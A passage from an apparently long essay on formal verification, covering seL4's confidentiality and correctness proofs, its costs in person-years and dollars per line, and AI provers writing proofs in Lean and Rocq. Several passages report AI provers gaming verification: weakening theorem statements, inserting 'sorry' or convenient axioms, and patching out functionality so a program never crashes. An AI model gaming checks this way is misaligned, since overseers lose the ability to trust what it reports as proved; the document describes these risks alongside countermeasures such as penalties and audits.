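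The policy can allow partition A to send to B, and B to C, while forbidding A to send directly to C. This is useful if B encrypts A's messages before they go out to a network.

The assumed attacker is strong in most respects. Every program on the system may be malicious and working with the others, and the attacker knows all the code and the whole configuration. In return, the theorem places several demands on whoever sets up the system:

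- The initial distribution of capabilities must match the policy.
- Every interrupt except the timer must be off. An interrupt is a signal by which a device demands attention, and seL4 doesn't isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. Device drivers have to keep checking their devices instead.
- Someone must store a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary where no partition can reach it. seL4 deletes an object when its last capability disappears, so without the spares one partition could detect what another had deleted.
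- Devices must not write directly to memory, and partitions must not be able to communicate through external devices.

The proof also assumes a single processor. In its model, every partition has access to the fixed schedule and can count timer ticks but has no finer clock, so the theorem does not cover most timing leaks. Murray and colleagues report that seL4 certainly had leaks through shared caches and shared devices at the time. In another leak they describe, a partition makes a kernel call just before its turn ends. The kernel finishes the call before switching, so the next partition starts late and can measure the delay. Clearing the caches at each switch and refusing calls near the end of a turn would reduce these leaks but slow the system somewhat.

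In May 2026, only two of the nine configurations listed in seL4's *Verified Configurations* had completed proofs of both integrity and confidentiality, one for a 32-bit Arm board and one for a 64-bit RISC-V board. The version for 64-bit Intel processors had only a proof of functional correctness. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that someone who has downloaded seL4 doesn't necessarily have a verified kernel, and that a system built on a verified configuration doesn't necessarily enforce isolation. According to the project's summary of its proofs, seL4 guarantees confidentiality between the domains of its scheduler, but not between every pair of threads, the separate streams of work within a program.

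### How specifications fail

Murray and colleagues give three reasons why published security proofs have turned out to be worthless: the proof was invalid, its assumptions were unrealistic, or the property was weaker than people thought. Proof checkers have nearly eliminated invalid proofs, but they do nothing about a weak property.

In the worst case the statement is vacuous, meaning that it is true for reasons unrelated to the program. The information-flow theorem could have had this flaw. Noninterference compares the states that two runs reach, so a kernel that froze during every call would satisfy it by leaving no later states to compare. Murray and colleagues rule this out with the functional-correctness proof, which shows that kernel calls finish, and an assumption that timer interrupts keep arriving. The theorem would also hold under a policy that let every partition send to every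 other, but it would then rule out almost no information flow.

AI provers make vacuity a more pressing problem. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. They cite a study of an AI agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. The proof assistant accepted 89.5% of the agent's statements as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. They also cite a study of AI-written specifications for Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Some of the specifications accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of the failures.

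A specification can also leave out something the attacker can do, as the password check's specification did by omitting the clock. Murray and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which someone moves seL4 to a processor with extra registers (small stores inside the processor) and forgets to clear them between partitions. Programs could pass secrets through those registers, yet the proof might still succeed because the kernel never reads them and the model doesn't include them.

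Other failures involve rules that nobody wrote down. Sewell and colleagues report that, before the integrity proof began, the team had found a few access-control violations in seL4's specification. They involved odd combinations of rights, such as read-only capabilities to threads, that nobody had examined closely. A kernel that implemented the specification perfectly would have had the same faults. The team fixed them by removing those rights.

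Violations of unwritten rules are also hard to confirm because they rarely cause crashes. For this reason, Anthropic focused on memory corruption when it tested Claude's ability to find vulnerabilities in open-source software.

### Whether specifications are now the bottleneck

In 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, reported asking Claude to formalise one of the company's software kits, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Some readers concluded that verification now took only a prompt, while others doubted that anyone knew what the proofs established.

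Tolmach and Klaus, writing in September for the verification company Runtime Verification, accept that the bugs were real. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything, someone has to decide whether the goal is memory safety, first-in-first-out order or something else, and whether the proof should allow for the computer running out of memory. Runtime Verification does such work for clients, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the example seems right.

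Writing in November, Keles agrees and adds that when a proof took years, readers could assume that a researcher hadn't staked a reputation on a trivial theorem. Peer reviewers and later users also examined the definitions. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, far more than those reviewers can handle. Keles also doubts that everything has a specification. A database has a fairly clear notion of correctness, whereas a user interface is more like a car seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula.

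There is good evidence that the bottleneck hasn't moved for every property. For Anthropic's October proofs about 123 libraries, software converted existing fuzz tests into specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. The same project proved that compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, a public standard. In both cases, people had already specified the required behavior by writing tests or agreeing on a standard. So Tolmach and Klaus seem right about rules specific to one program, but less so about crashes, memory errors and published formats.

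AI systems may also help recover rules that nobody wrote down. In December Anthropic published a comparison of four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. An earlier project, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), tested an agent on 100 popular Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, inferred properties the functions should have, and searched for violations with automatically generated inputs. It found hundreds of potential bugs, which Anthropic reviewed carefully before reporting any to the maintainers.

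Reviewing inferred rules is hard to avoid, because a violation may mean only that the agent guessed the rule wrong. An AI system can easily draft a specification, but someone who knows what the program is for still has to decide whether the draft is right. People who can review specifications may turn out to be scarcer than people who can write them.

### Testing a specification

A theorem is vacuous if no realistic input satisfies all of its assumptions, so the simplest check is to find one that does.

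A stronger check is to introduce a fault into the program on purpose and try to prove the theorem again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't exclude that fault. For example, a memory-safety specification will still accept the buffer program without the line that copies each byte, but a functional specification should reject it. A failed proof attempt shows less, because the prover may have missed a proof that exists.

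Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, used seeded faults to test Alive2, a verifier that checks whether a compiler's changes to a program preserve its behaviour. They generated random functions, altered each one slightly, and ran both versions, keeping only the pairs that gave different results. They then ran Alive2 on each pair. Any verdict that the two versions were equivalent would have been wrong.

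Old vulnerabilities make good seeded faults because they are mistakes people have actually made. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) recommends that when a bug gets past a fuzzer, the programmer first improve the fuzzer until it finds the bug, and only then fix the program. The same practice would suit specifications. When a specification misses a vulnerability, the programmer would first strengthen it until it rules the vulnerability out, and then fix the program.

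If a specification can run as a program, its output can be compared with the real program's, much as Andrews and Zhang's agents compared their Lean translations with the real Python. matklad demonstrates the method on a Rust library for searching text with patterns. Given the pattern `.abb|b` and the text `zabb`, an old version matched only the final `b` when it should have matched the whole text. matklad's fuzzer found this bug and another, but matklad knew about the first in advance and concedes that this makes the result weak evidence. When the outputs differ, the mistake may be in either the specification or the code. The method misses any mistake that both share.

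Proving a security theorem about a functional specification also tests the specification. The information-flow proof exposed the leak through deleted objects, which Murray and colleagues say nobody had explicitly considered. seL4's developers also still run ordinary tests on verified code. They call this "testing the specification", since the tests check whether the kernel's interface is what they intended.

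## What proofs by hand cost: seL4 and other verified programs

The doubters' first two premises are that small programs have taken person-decades to prove and that the effort rises with size. Most of the evidence for both comes from the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has full access to the machine, so one mistake in it can defeat the protection of every other program. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved everything they could, including device drivers, out of the kernel and into ordinary programs.

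Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, designed the seL4 kernel and proved its functional correctness between April 2005 and July 2009. A similar project in the late 1970s, UCLA Secure Unix, finished 90% of its specification but only 20% of its proofs about the code in 5 person-years, according to *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014).

### From the specification to machine code

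The seL4 proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The scheduler, which chooses the thread that runs next, shows how they differ:

- The abstract specification describes what the kernel does. Its scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread.
- The executable model describes how the kernel does it. Its scheduler keeps a queue for each priority and searches from the highest priority down. The developers wrote this version as a working prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and a tool translated it into Isabelle.
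- The C code does the same job with pointers and linked lists. The developers wrote its 8,700 lines by hand to make it fast.

The team proved that the executable model refines the abstract specification and that the C code refines the executable model, so the specification permits everything the C code can do.

Each of these proofs needs a relation between the states of the two descriptions. For the scheduler, it might require the linked lists in C to hold the same threads as the queues in the model. Suppose the C code is in state s and the model is in a related state σ. The team had to show that whenever the C code can step from s to s′, the model can step from σ to some σ′ related to s′. They had to show this for every kind of step, using the same relation throughout. Programs running on the kernel may change any memory they have access to, in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs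 too.

According to *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*, invariants took up 80% of the effort in the first refinement, and the team proved about 80 of them for the executable model. For example, the priority queues duplicate information in each thread's own record, so the team had to prove that the two always agree. That proof had to cover the rest of the kernel as well as the scheduler, because any other operation might make them disagree. The step down to C was much easier, since the Haskell prototype was already close to the C code.

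The 2009 theorem covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, leaving out the start-up code, and it assumed that the compiler was correct. Two researchers later removed that assumption. A tool imports the compiled kernel into a proof assistant, and automatic solvers check that it behaves as the C code does in the team's model of C. They found no real compiler bugs, only small mismatches between that model and how the compiler interprets C. seL4's developers now state their main theorem for the binary code on ARM and RISC-V processors.

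The programmers also had to write a kernel that suited the proof. They gave up some features of C, including `goto` and calls through function pointers, and switched interrupts off during most kernel operations so that each would run to completion. In 2014 their fastest unverified version passed a message in 188 processor cycles, while the verified version took 227. The longest possible wait before an interrupt was handled was about ten times what seemed achievable, because shortening it would have meant proving many more invariants.

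### The faults the proof found

By the time the team began verifying the C code, students had used the kernel in several projects and other developers were moving it to Intel processors. That work had exposed 16 bugs. The proof exposed another 144, for a total of 160, or about one for every 54 lines.

Most of the bugs in the C code were typing errors, misreadings of the executable model, or changes made in one place and forgotten in another. For example, the interrupt controller on ARM chips returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the kernel tested for that value, but the code in one place tested for zero. Many of these mistakes could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

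The first refinement led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable model. Roughly half of these changes fixed bugs in the design, and the rest made the proof easier. Typical bugs were missing checks on what users passed to the kernel, and side effects that broke an invariant in the middle of an operation.

Nobody had tested the C code systematically before the proof started, so these counts don't show that testing would have missed 90% of the bugs. But Klein and colleagues (2014) were surprised by how many simple typing errors remained in the executable model, which they had tested fairly well.

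### How many person-years

People have quoted the effort behind seL4 as 11, 20 and 25 person-years, and all three figures have some basis. The 2014 paper contains the fullest breakdown:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Building the kernel (Haskell prototype and C code) | 2.2 |
| Reusable tools and proof libraries | 9 |
| Writing the abstract specification and setting up the executable model | 0.5 |
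| Proving that the model refines the specification | 8 |
| Proving that the C code refines the model | 3 |
| Verifying a faster route for common messages | 0.4 |
| Integrity proof | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality proof | 3.4 |
| Verifying the compiled binary | 2 |
| Specifying and verifying how capabilities are distributed | 2 |

The two refinement proofs for seL4 took 11 person-years. Adding the tools and specifications brings the total to 20.5, which people usually round to 20. Including the kernel itself raises it to 22.7, and including everything else in the table raises it to about 31.

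The figure of 25 person-years is older and rougher. *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* (Klein, 2010) gave it as the effort for the whole project, including exploratory work and models that the team later abandoned. The figure has caused some confusion. A 2012 article claimed that verified software costs 25 times as much to develop as software with no testing at all. A contributor to the seL4 mailing list couldn't find a source for that multiple, but noted that people were citing 25 person-years at the time, and recommended the 2014 paper instead.

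seL4's proof contains about 165,000 lines of hand-written Isabelle, with 110,000 in the first refinement and 55,000 in the second, according to *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) by Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's designers. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives 200,000 hand-written lines, but Heiser points out that this total includes proofs a program generated.

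The security theorems took little effort by comparison. Integrity and the companion theorem about authority took 7.4 person-months. Confidentiality took 40.7, but only half of that went into the confidentiality proof. The team spent 18.5 person-months removing choices that the abstract specification had left open and repairing the earlier proofs, and another 1.8 changing the scheduler. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving confidentiality directly for the C code instead of the abstract specification would have taken at least 20 person-years.

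### Dollars per line

The published estimates of seL4's cost per line of code differ by a factor of more than five:

| Estimate | What it covers | Person-years | Dollars per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein, 2010 | The whole project, with abandoned work | 25 | 700 |
| Klein, 2010 | Verification of the kernel alone | 12 | under 350 |
| Klein, 2010 | Repeating the verification for similar code | 8 to 10 | about 230 |
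| Klein and colleagues, 2014 | Kernel, correctness proof and tools | 22.7 | 362 |
| Klein and colleagues, 2014 | Repeating all this for a new kernel | 8 | 127 |

The estimates cover different work and use different labour rates. Multiplying $700 by 8,700 lines and dividing by 25 person-years gives about $240,000 per person-year. The same calculation for the $362 estimate gives about $140,000. The two figures near $350 therefore agree only by coincidence, since the $362 estimate covers nearly twice as much work as the other at a little over half the labour rate.

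In *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (2014), Potts, Bourquin and colleagues give $362 per line as the cost of seL4's correctness proof, but that figure includes building the kernel. They add $78 per line for the security proofs and estimate that repeating the work would cost about $200 per line. Some of them worked for General Dynamics, which was selling secure kernels.

seL4's developers like to compare their costs with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products. Its levels run up to EAL7, and an industry rule of thumb puts the second-highest, EAL6, at $1,000 per line. By that rule seL4 would have cost $8.7 million. (A 2009 paper by the team gave the rule as $10,000 per line, which they later called an embarrassing typo.) Even EAL7 doesn't require a formal proof connecting the design to the code.

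Klein concedes that this comparison is "not entirely fair". The Common Criteria mostly concern security properties, not functional correctness, and verification is only one part of a certification. The $1,000 also covers designing and writing the software. Still, the gap is large enough that it seems reasonable to conclude that, for a small kernel, a full proof cost less than the strictest conventional process.

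The proof looks expensive compared with ordinary software. At $140,000 per person-year, the 2.2 person-years spent building seL4 come to about $35 per line, a tenth of the total. But this may understate the cost of conventional software, since it leaves out years of bug fixing after release. A standard estimation tool predicts 4 person-years for a kernel of seL4's size, and a German team reported about 6 for Pistachio, a comparable unverified kernel. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues put the cost at about five times that of good conventional engineering. Repeating the project would take an estimated 8 person-years, only twice the estimation tool's figure, but that assumes the same methods and the existing tools.

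### Other verified programs

The proof-to-code ratio, the number of lines of proof divided by the number of lines of program, is the usual way to compare verification projects. Heiser collected these sizes, in thousands of lines:

| System | Method | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof-to-code ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | by hand in Isabelle | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 |
| CertiKOS, a kernel | by hand in Coq | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 |
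| SeKVM, which runs virtual machines | by hand in Coq | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 |
| Ironclad, a set of secure applications | solver, in Dafny | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 |
| Unnamed system X | solver, in Verus | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 |
| Unnamed system Y | solver, in Verus | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 |

With Dafny and Verus, programmers write specifications and hints alongside the code, and an automatic solver tries to fill in the proof. The two largest solver-based systems have the lowest ratios in the table. Heiser tentatively concludes that solvers cut the amount of proof by about a factor of five compared with hand-written proofs, but only for specifications simple enough for a solver to handle.

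Other well-known projects are harder to fit into the table because a ratio of proof to code would mean something different for each. IronFleet, a pair of distributed systems that Microsoft researchers verified in Dafny in 2015, had about 39,000 lines of proof for 5,100 lines of code, a ratio of nearly 8, and took 3.7 person-years, including developing the method. CompCert, a C compiler, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq by 2009. Xavier Leroy wrote the compiler itself in Coq too, and about three-quarters of the lines were proof. FSCQ, a file system that provably survives crashes, also mixes code and proof in Coq. In HACL\*, a cryptographic library from 2017, about 23,000 lines of code and proof in a language called F\* generate about 7,000 lines of C.

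Heiser thinks the ratio of proof to code is meaningless even when it can be calculated, because it ignores how much the specification requires. For a function that sorts a list, a weak specification might require only that the output be in order and have the right length. A function that always returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy it. Requiring every number in the output to appear in the input rules that out, but `[1, 0, 1]` could still come back as `[0, 0, 1]`. A full specification also has to count how often each number occurs. The proof gets longer with each specification while the code stays the same, so the most useful theorem has the highest ratio.

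The number of lines in a proof can also understate the work behind it. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users and reported that, despite the automation, few developers use such tools because of the effort they require. When a solver fails, someone has to work out which hint it needed, and the length of the finished proof may reflect little of the time this took.

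### Does the cost rise with size?

Researchers at NICTA tried to find out what determines the cost of a proof, using records from seL4. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* summarises three studies.

One study compared the specification of each kernel call with the C code that implements it and found a linear relationship between their lengths. Another found that effort rises linearly with proof length, so a proof with twice as many lines took about twice as many person-weeks. This second result is based on six proofs and three specifications, plus records of 24 individual contributions.

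The claim that ten times the code needs a hundred times the work is based on a quadratic relationship found in the third study. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate theorems in a large proof. They measured the size of a lemma's statement by the number of different definitions it depends on, and the length of its proof in lines. Proof length grew roughly with the square of statement size, so a lemma that involved twice as many definitions tended to need a proof about four times as long.

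Together, the studies suggest that effort grows with the square of the program's size. This is plausible, because a larger program has more invariants and also more operations that might break each of them. Heiser's table offers some support. Dividing lines of proof by the square of the lines of code, both in thousands, gives 2.3 for seL4, 2.2 for CertiKOS and 1.7 for SeKVM. These ratios are close for three separate teams, but three systems are a very small sample, and dividing by the square of the specification's length instead gives CertiKOS a ratio far from the other two.

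There are other reasons for caution. The correlation was much weaker until the researchers left out definitions that a lemma mentions but its proof never uses, and nobody knows which those are before writing the proof. The multiplier also varied widely between projects. Other researchers checked about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs and found that the quadratic pattern fitted only about 50 well, though software proofs were over-represented among those 50.

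More importantly, the study compared lemmas, not programs. If a program doubles in size, its proof may need lemmas that are twice as complicated, or it may need twice as many lemmas of the same kind. The quadratic finding implies a quadrupling of effort only in the first case.

Which of these happens depends on how well the program divides into parts. In a simple calculation, Heiser supposes that verifying a specification of size S takes S² units of effort. Splitting the system into k equal, independent parts reduces this to (S/k)² for each part, or S²/k in total. If the parts stay the same size as the system grows, k grows in proportion to S, and so does the total effort. In reality, the parts' specifications will be longer in total than a single one would be, and somebody also has to prove that the parts work together.

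seL4 gets little benefit from this, because nearly everything in it depends on everything else. Heiser jokes that a microkernel is the "black gunk" left over once its designers have taken out all the easy parts. A typical 10,000 lines of application code may therefore be easier to prove than seL4 was, as Klein also expected in 2010. So the second premise is right that bigger programs cost more, but the evidence doesn't establish that the cost of every program grows with the square of its size.

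### Extrapolating to Linux

The Linux kernel is the obvious example of what these costs would mean for a large program. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reports that the kernel had 41,605,120 lines on 1 November. Excluding comments and blank lines, as the seL4 team did, it had 31,417,938, about 3,600 times as many as seL4.

If effort grows in proportion to code size, proving a program 3,600 times the size of seL4 would take about 40,000 person-years, based on the 11 person-years spent on the seL4-specific proof. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, the proof would be about 600 million lines long, and at $362 per line of code it would cost about $11 billion. If effort grows with the square of code size, the proof would take more than 140 million person-years.

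The gap between 40,000 and 140 million comes entirely from the assumption about modularity. Heiser's formula gives the lower figure if Linux splits into about 3,600 independent parts, each as hard to verify as seL4, with no extra work to fit them together. But Linux's parts are not independent, because all of its kernel code runs with full access to memory. A proof about the file system would have to assume that no driver ever overwrites the file system's data, and someone would first have to prove at least that much about every driver.

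The estimate makes several other generous assumptions:

- Linux has no formal specification. At seL4's proportions it would need about 18 million lines of one.
- The seL4 proof was for a single processor, on which the kernel does one thing at a time. Linux runs on many processors at once, and reasoning about concurrent code is much harder.
- seL4's developers avoided C features that were awkward to verify, whereas Linux programmers use `goto` and function pointers freely.
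- Linux keeps changing. Developers added nearly half a million lines of code while preparing version 7.4 alone, which would be over 600 person-years of proof at seL4's rate.

Some assumptions raise the estimate. The calculation covers all of Linux, which few people need. Antipov (2026) reports in *108 тысяч файлов и почти 44 млн строк* that drivers for AMD graphics chips account for more than 6.3 million lines of Linux 7.2, and a computer without such a chip doesn't need them. The calculation also assumes proving functional correctness for all the code, but proving only memory safety would take less work.

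The figure of 40,000 person-years is therefore a poor forecast, but it does show that verifying Linux was impractical with the methods of 2009. Klein likewise judged in 2010 that it was infeasible to prove the functional correctness of systems with millions of lines of code.

### The case that verified software would become cheaper

In 2016 Heiser argued in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* that verified software would eventually cost no more than ordinary software. He started by comparing seL4 with Pistachio, and reckoned that seL4 had cost only two to three times as much. His figure for seL4, under $400 per line, supposedly left out one-off spending on tools, though the 2014 breakdown includes it. Pistachio's developers also still had to find and fix bugs after release, which the seL4 team had largely avoided.

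The plan for closing the rest of the gap was a new programming language called Cogent. Its compiler translates a program into C and produces a specification in Isabelle, along with a proof that the C code matches it. Programmers then have to prove by hand only that this specification meets a more abstract one. For seL4, that would have removed the second refinement and some of the first. Heiser estimated that this would reduce the effort by between a third and a half.

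Heiser's group tried Cogent on file systems and fully verified two operations in one of them, BilbyFS. The first took 5,700 lines of proof for 300 lines of Cogent, and the second took 1,800 for 200. The work took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines of code, compared with 1.4 for seL4. The file systems moved data about as fast as versions written in C but used roughly twice as much processor time.

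These results are encouraging but limited. The larger operation has a proof-to-code ratio of 19, the same as seL4's, so the improvement is more in effort than in proof length. Heiser also warned against concluding much from 500 lines of code, because effort seemed to grow roughly with the square of the size. Part of the reduction in effort came from the file system itself, which is more modular than a microkernel can be.

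Heiser expected to close the gap "in a few years". But by April 2025, he didn't expect anybody to verify a system like seL4 at significantly lower cost any time soon, and he gave automatic solvers a "snowball's chance in hell" of handling that much complexity.

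## What proofs written by AI cost

Heiser's forecast of April 2025 held for less than eighteen months. Between August and November 2026, several teams published proofs that AI agents had written almost entirely. They covered a kernel about three-quarters the size of seL4, part of the Signal messenger, and fuzz tests for 123 libraries. The kernel proof took 102 days and the others weeks. Writing proofs now takes people little work, but they still have to choose the properties to prove, build the models, review both, and pay for the computing.

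### How an AI prover works

An AI prover is usually a language model connected to a proof assistant. When the proof checker rejects an attempt, the prover uses the error message to write the next one.

Consider one step of the buffer proof from the first section, in which the prover has to show that a write stays inside the 16-byte buffer. Lean would display the step roughly like this:

```
offset n i : Nat
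h1 : i < n
⊢ offset + i < 16
```

The prover may assume what is above the last line and has to prove the last line. It might proceed as follows:

1. The prover cites a lemma that it seems to remember. Lean rejects the attempt because no lemma has that name.
2. The prover tries `omega`, an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic. This fails too, and the error message describes what a counterexample could look like. One is `offset` = 16, `n` = 1 and `i` = 0.
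3. The counterexample breaks the program's bounds check, so the prover can tell that its assumptions don't include the check. It adds `offset + n <= 16` to the loop invariant, and now also has to prove that this holds before the first pass and after every pass.
4. With the stronger invariant, `omega` succeeds and Lean accepts the step.

The loop depends on good error messages. Rocq, Isabelle and Lean show exactly what remains to be proved when an attempt fails, while tools like Dafny may report only which condition their solver couldn't establish. In one experiment, an agent built an interpreter for RISC-V programs and a Rocq proof about its core without human help. A Dafny version of the agent didn't finish under the same 30-minute settings.

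Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because it doesn't matter if they "hallucinate nonsense". If only one in a hundred of a model's attempts is valid, a proof checker can find it without anyone having to read them all, and that proof is as sound as one written by an expert. The failed attempts waste computing time but don't make the result less reliable.

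That protection covers only the proof. An agent can also get past the checker by writing `sorry`, a placeholder that makes Lean or Isabelle accept a step without proof, or by adding a convenient axiom. Software can easily detect both. A weakened theorem is harder to notice. For example, an agent might add `offset + n <= 16` to the theorem's assumptions instead of to the invariant. So the people who run AI provers usually don't let them change the final theorem without review.

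### From single lemmas to whole projects

Researchers first tested AI provers on individual theorems from seL4. They removed the human proof of a theorem and had a language model write a new one. The best early result came from a project called Selene, in which GPT-4 proved 27.06% of 340 theorems. Another early project, FVELER, proved between 5.75% and 8.17% of its own selection of theorems.

Language models still made elementary mistakes on these theorems in 2026. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that human experts proved in three steps. Two models that reason at length before answering failed to prove it after about a minute. They misused `wp`, an Isabelle command that works backwards through a program to find what must hold before it runs, and they cited lemmas that don't exist.

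In February 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, reported a success rate of 51.67% on 660 seL4 theorems. Their prover is small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters, and can run on a company's own computers. They trained it on about 200,000 explanations of single steps from other seL4 proofs. A theorem counted as proved if Isabelle accepted any of up to 256 attempts:

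| Attempts allowed per theorem | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 5 | 37.12% |
| 64 | 46.36% |
| 128 | 50.00% |
| 256 | 51.67% |

One prover solved 37% of the theorems in five attempts, and increasing the number of attempts to 64 added only 9 percentage points. If every theorem had been equally hard, it would have solved nearly all of them in 64 attempts. Some theorems were easy for it, while others were beyond its ability, and more attempts did little to help with those.

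The 27% and 52% figures are not directly comparable because the two projects chose their theorems differently, and there are other reasons to discount the higher figure. Zhang and colleagues gave the prover the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used. On a subset of 105 theorems, it proved 57 with this help and 24 without it. The 341 proofs it found were also short, with 670 steps in total, or about two each. It proved only 13 of the 46 theorems in the category that connects the kernel's design to the C code.

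Other provers do better on other projects. *RAIN* (2026) reports a success rate of over 90% on Parcas, a collection of Rocq proofs. The language model RAIN used was released before the proofs were published, so it couldn't have memorised them. RAIN also cost much less to run than general-purpose coding agents.

None of these tests required the prover to plan a whole proof, but in a large verification project, much of the work is deciding which invariants and lemmas to prove. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a stage when Claude could complete many complicated steps by itself but still needed an expert as its "project manager".

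In June 2026, Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, described a project at about that stage. Ilya Sergey had verified the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for financial contracts on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data. The proof was 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days. Without AI, it would have taken an estimated five to six months, or four to five times as long. Claude handled routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but Sergey had to supply the new strategies.

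By August, agents were doing more of the work, but people still supervised them closely. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports 22 theorems about a decompression library in which someone hid a backdoor in 2024. The agents needed 1,595 sessions for `lzma_decode`, and people controlled the models and specifications throughout.

### Proofs about 123 libraries

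In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem published proofs based on 239 existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the method works:

1. A compiler turns a library and its fuzz test into one RISC-V program. It adds checks that stop the program if it accesses memory wrongly or does something the C language leaves undefined, so these faults show up as crashes.
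2. Other software combines the program with Theorem's models of the processor and of Linux, and generates a theorem that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of this theorem by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new theorem about the patched program, and Claude tries to prove that.

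Claude could cheat by patching out the program's functionality, because a program that does nothing never crashes. The team therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every change.

According to EconoTimes, the work took a few weeks. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is very unlikely to try. When a fuzz test checks for more than crashes, the theorem covers those checks too. For example, some tests compress data, decompress it and compare the result with the original.

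OpenNET puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Keles puts it at a billion lines but doesn't explain the number. If it includes drafts, Claude wrote between five and six lines for every line in the finished proofs.

Raising the 64 MB limit on inputs would require regenerating and reproving each theorem. The theorems also assume a fixed amount of memory and a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in. Most people instead run these libraries on Intel, AMD or Arm processors and load the standard C library separately. Some of the proofs cover versions that Claude patched and don't apply to unpatched copies. Claude couldn't prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those along with the proofs for targets that needed no changes. By November, outsiders could inspect proofs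 for 32 of the 123 libraries.

### What the fuzz tests leave out

A theorem about a fuzz test covers only the way that test calls the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented library that reads data from a stream. Its reading function should never return more bytes than are left, but it mistakenly compares each request with the total length of the data. The fuzz test opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. A single read starts at the beginning, where the number of bytes left equals the total length, so a prover can show that the test never crashes despite the bug.

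The library is unsafe even though the theorem is true, because an ordinary program might read from the same stream twice. If the stream holds 64 bytes and the program asks for 40 each time, the second read runs from position 40 to position 80, which is 16 bytes past the end.

Lim and colleagues then examined 29 of the 32 libraries with published proofs. On average, the fuzz tests used 22.1% of the functions that a library offers to other programs. For cJSON, a library that reads a common data format, the figure was 6.5%.

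They propose replacing each fuzz test with a program that turns its input into an arbitrary sequence of permitted calls. A proof about that program would cover everyone who uses the library as its documentation requires. They had AI agents write such programs for the 29 libraries, which raised average coverage to 89.3%, and running the programs as tests revealed new bugs. But they haven't done the proofs. A prover can follow a fixed sequence of calls from start to finish, but for sequences of any length it has to find an invariant that holds in every state the library can be in between calls. Finding invariants took the most effort in the seL4 proof, so Anthropic's few weeks may be a poor guide to how long verifying whole libraries would take.

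### The ratio for cJSON

cJSON's proof has about 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C, a proof-to-code ratio of about 1,600. The ratio for seL4 is 19. It would be a mistake to conclude that AI proofs are 80 times less efficient, for several reasons.

Claude had to reason about more than the 391 lines of C, because the theorem is about the compiled program, which also contains the fuzz test, the compiler's added checks and parts of the standard C library. If cJSON's program has the 18,000 instructions typical of the project, its proof has about 35 lines per instruction. The count of C code is also debatable. Lim and colleagues find 4,002 lines in cJSON's core, which would give about 160 lines of proof per line of C. The 391-line count is presumably closer to the code that the fuzz test reaches.

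The theorems differ too. seL4's developers proved that their kernel does what its specification describes, which is much more than never crashing, so one would expect a lower ratio for cJSON. The ratio is probably high because machine code is so detailed and nobody had a reason to keep the proof short. seL4's developers had to write and maintain every line themselves, so they had a strong incentive to find and reuse general lemmas.

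The length of a proof no longer indicates how much work people did. The seL4 team wrote 165,000 lines in 11 person-years, or 15,000 lines per person-year. At that rate, Anthropic's 180 million lines would have taken 12,000 person-years. Anthropic's announcement lists 15 authors. If all of them had worked full time for four weeks, they would have spent a little over one person-year, not counting Theorem's earlier work on the models.

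### Signal's encryption

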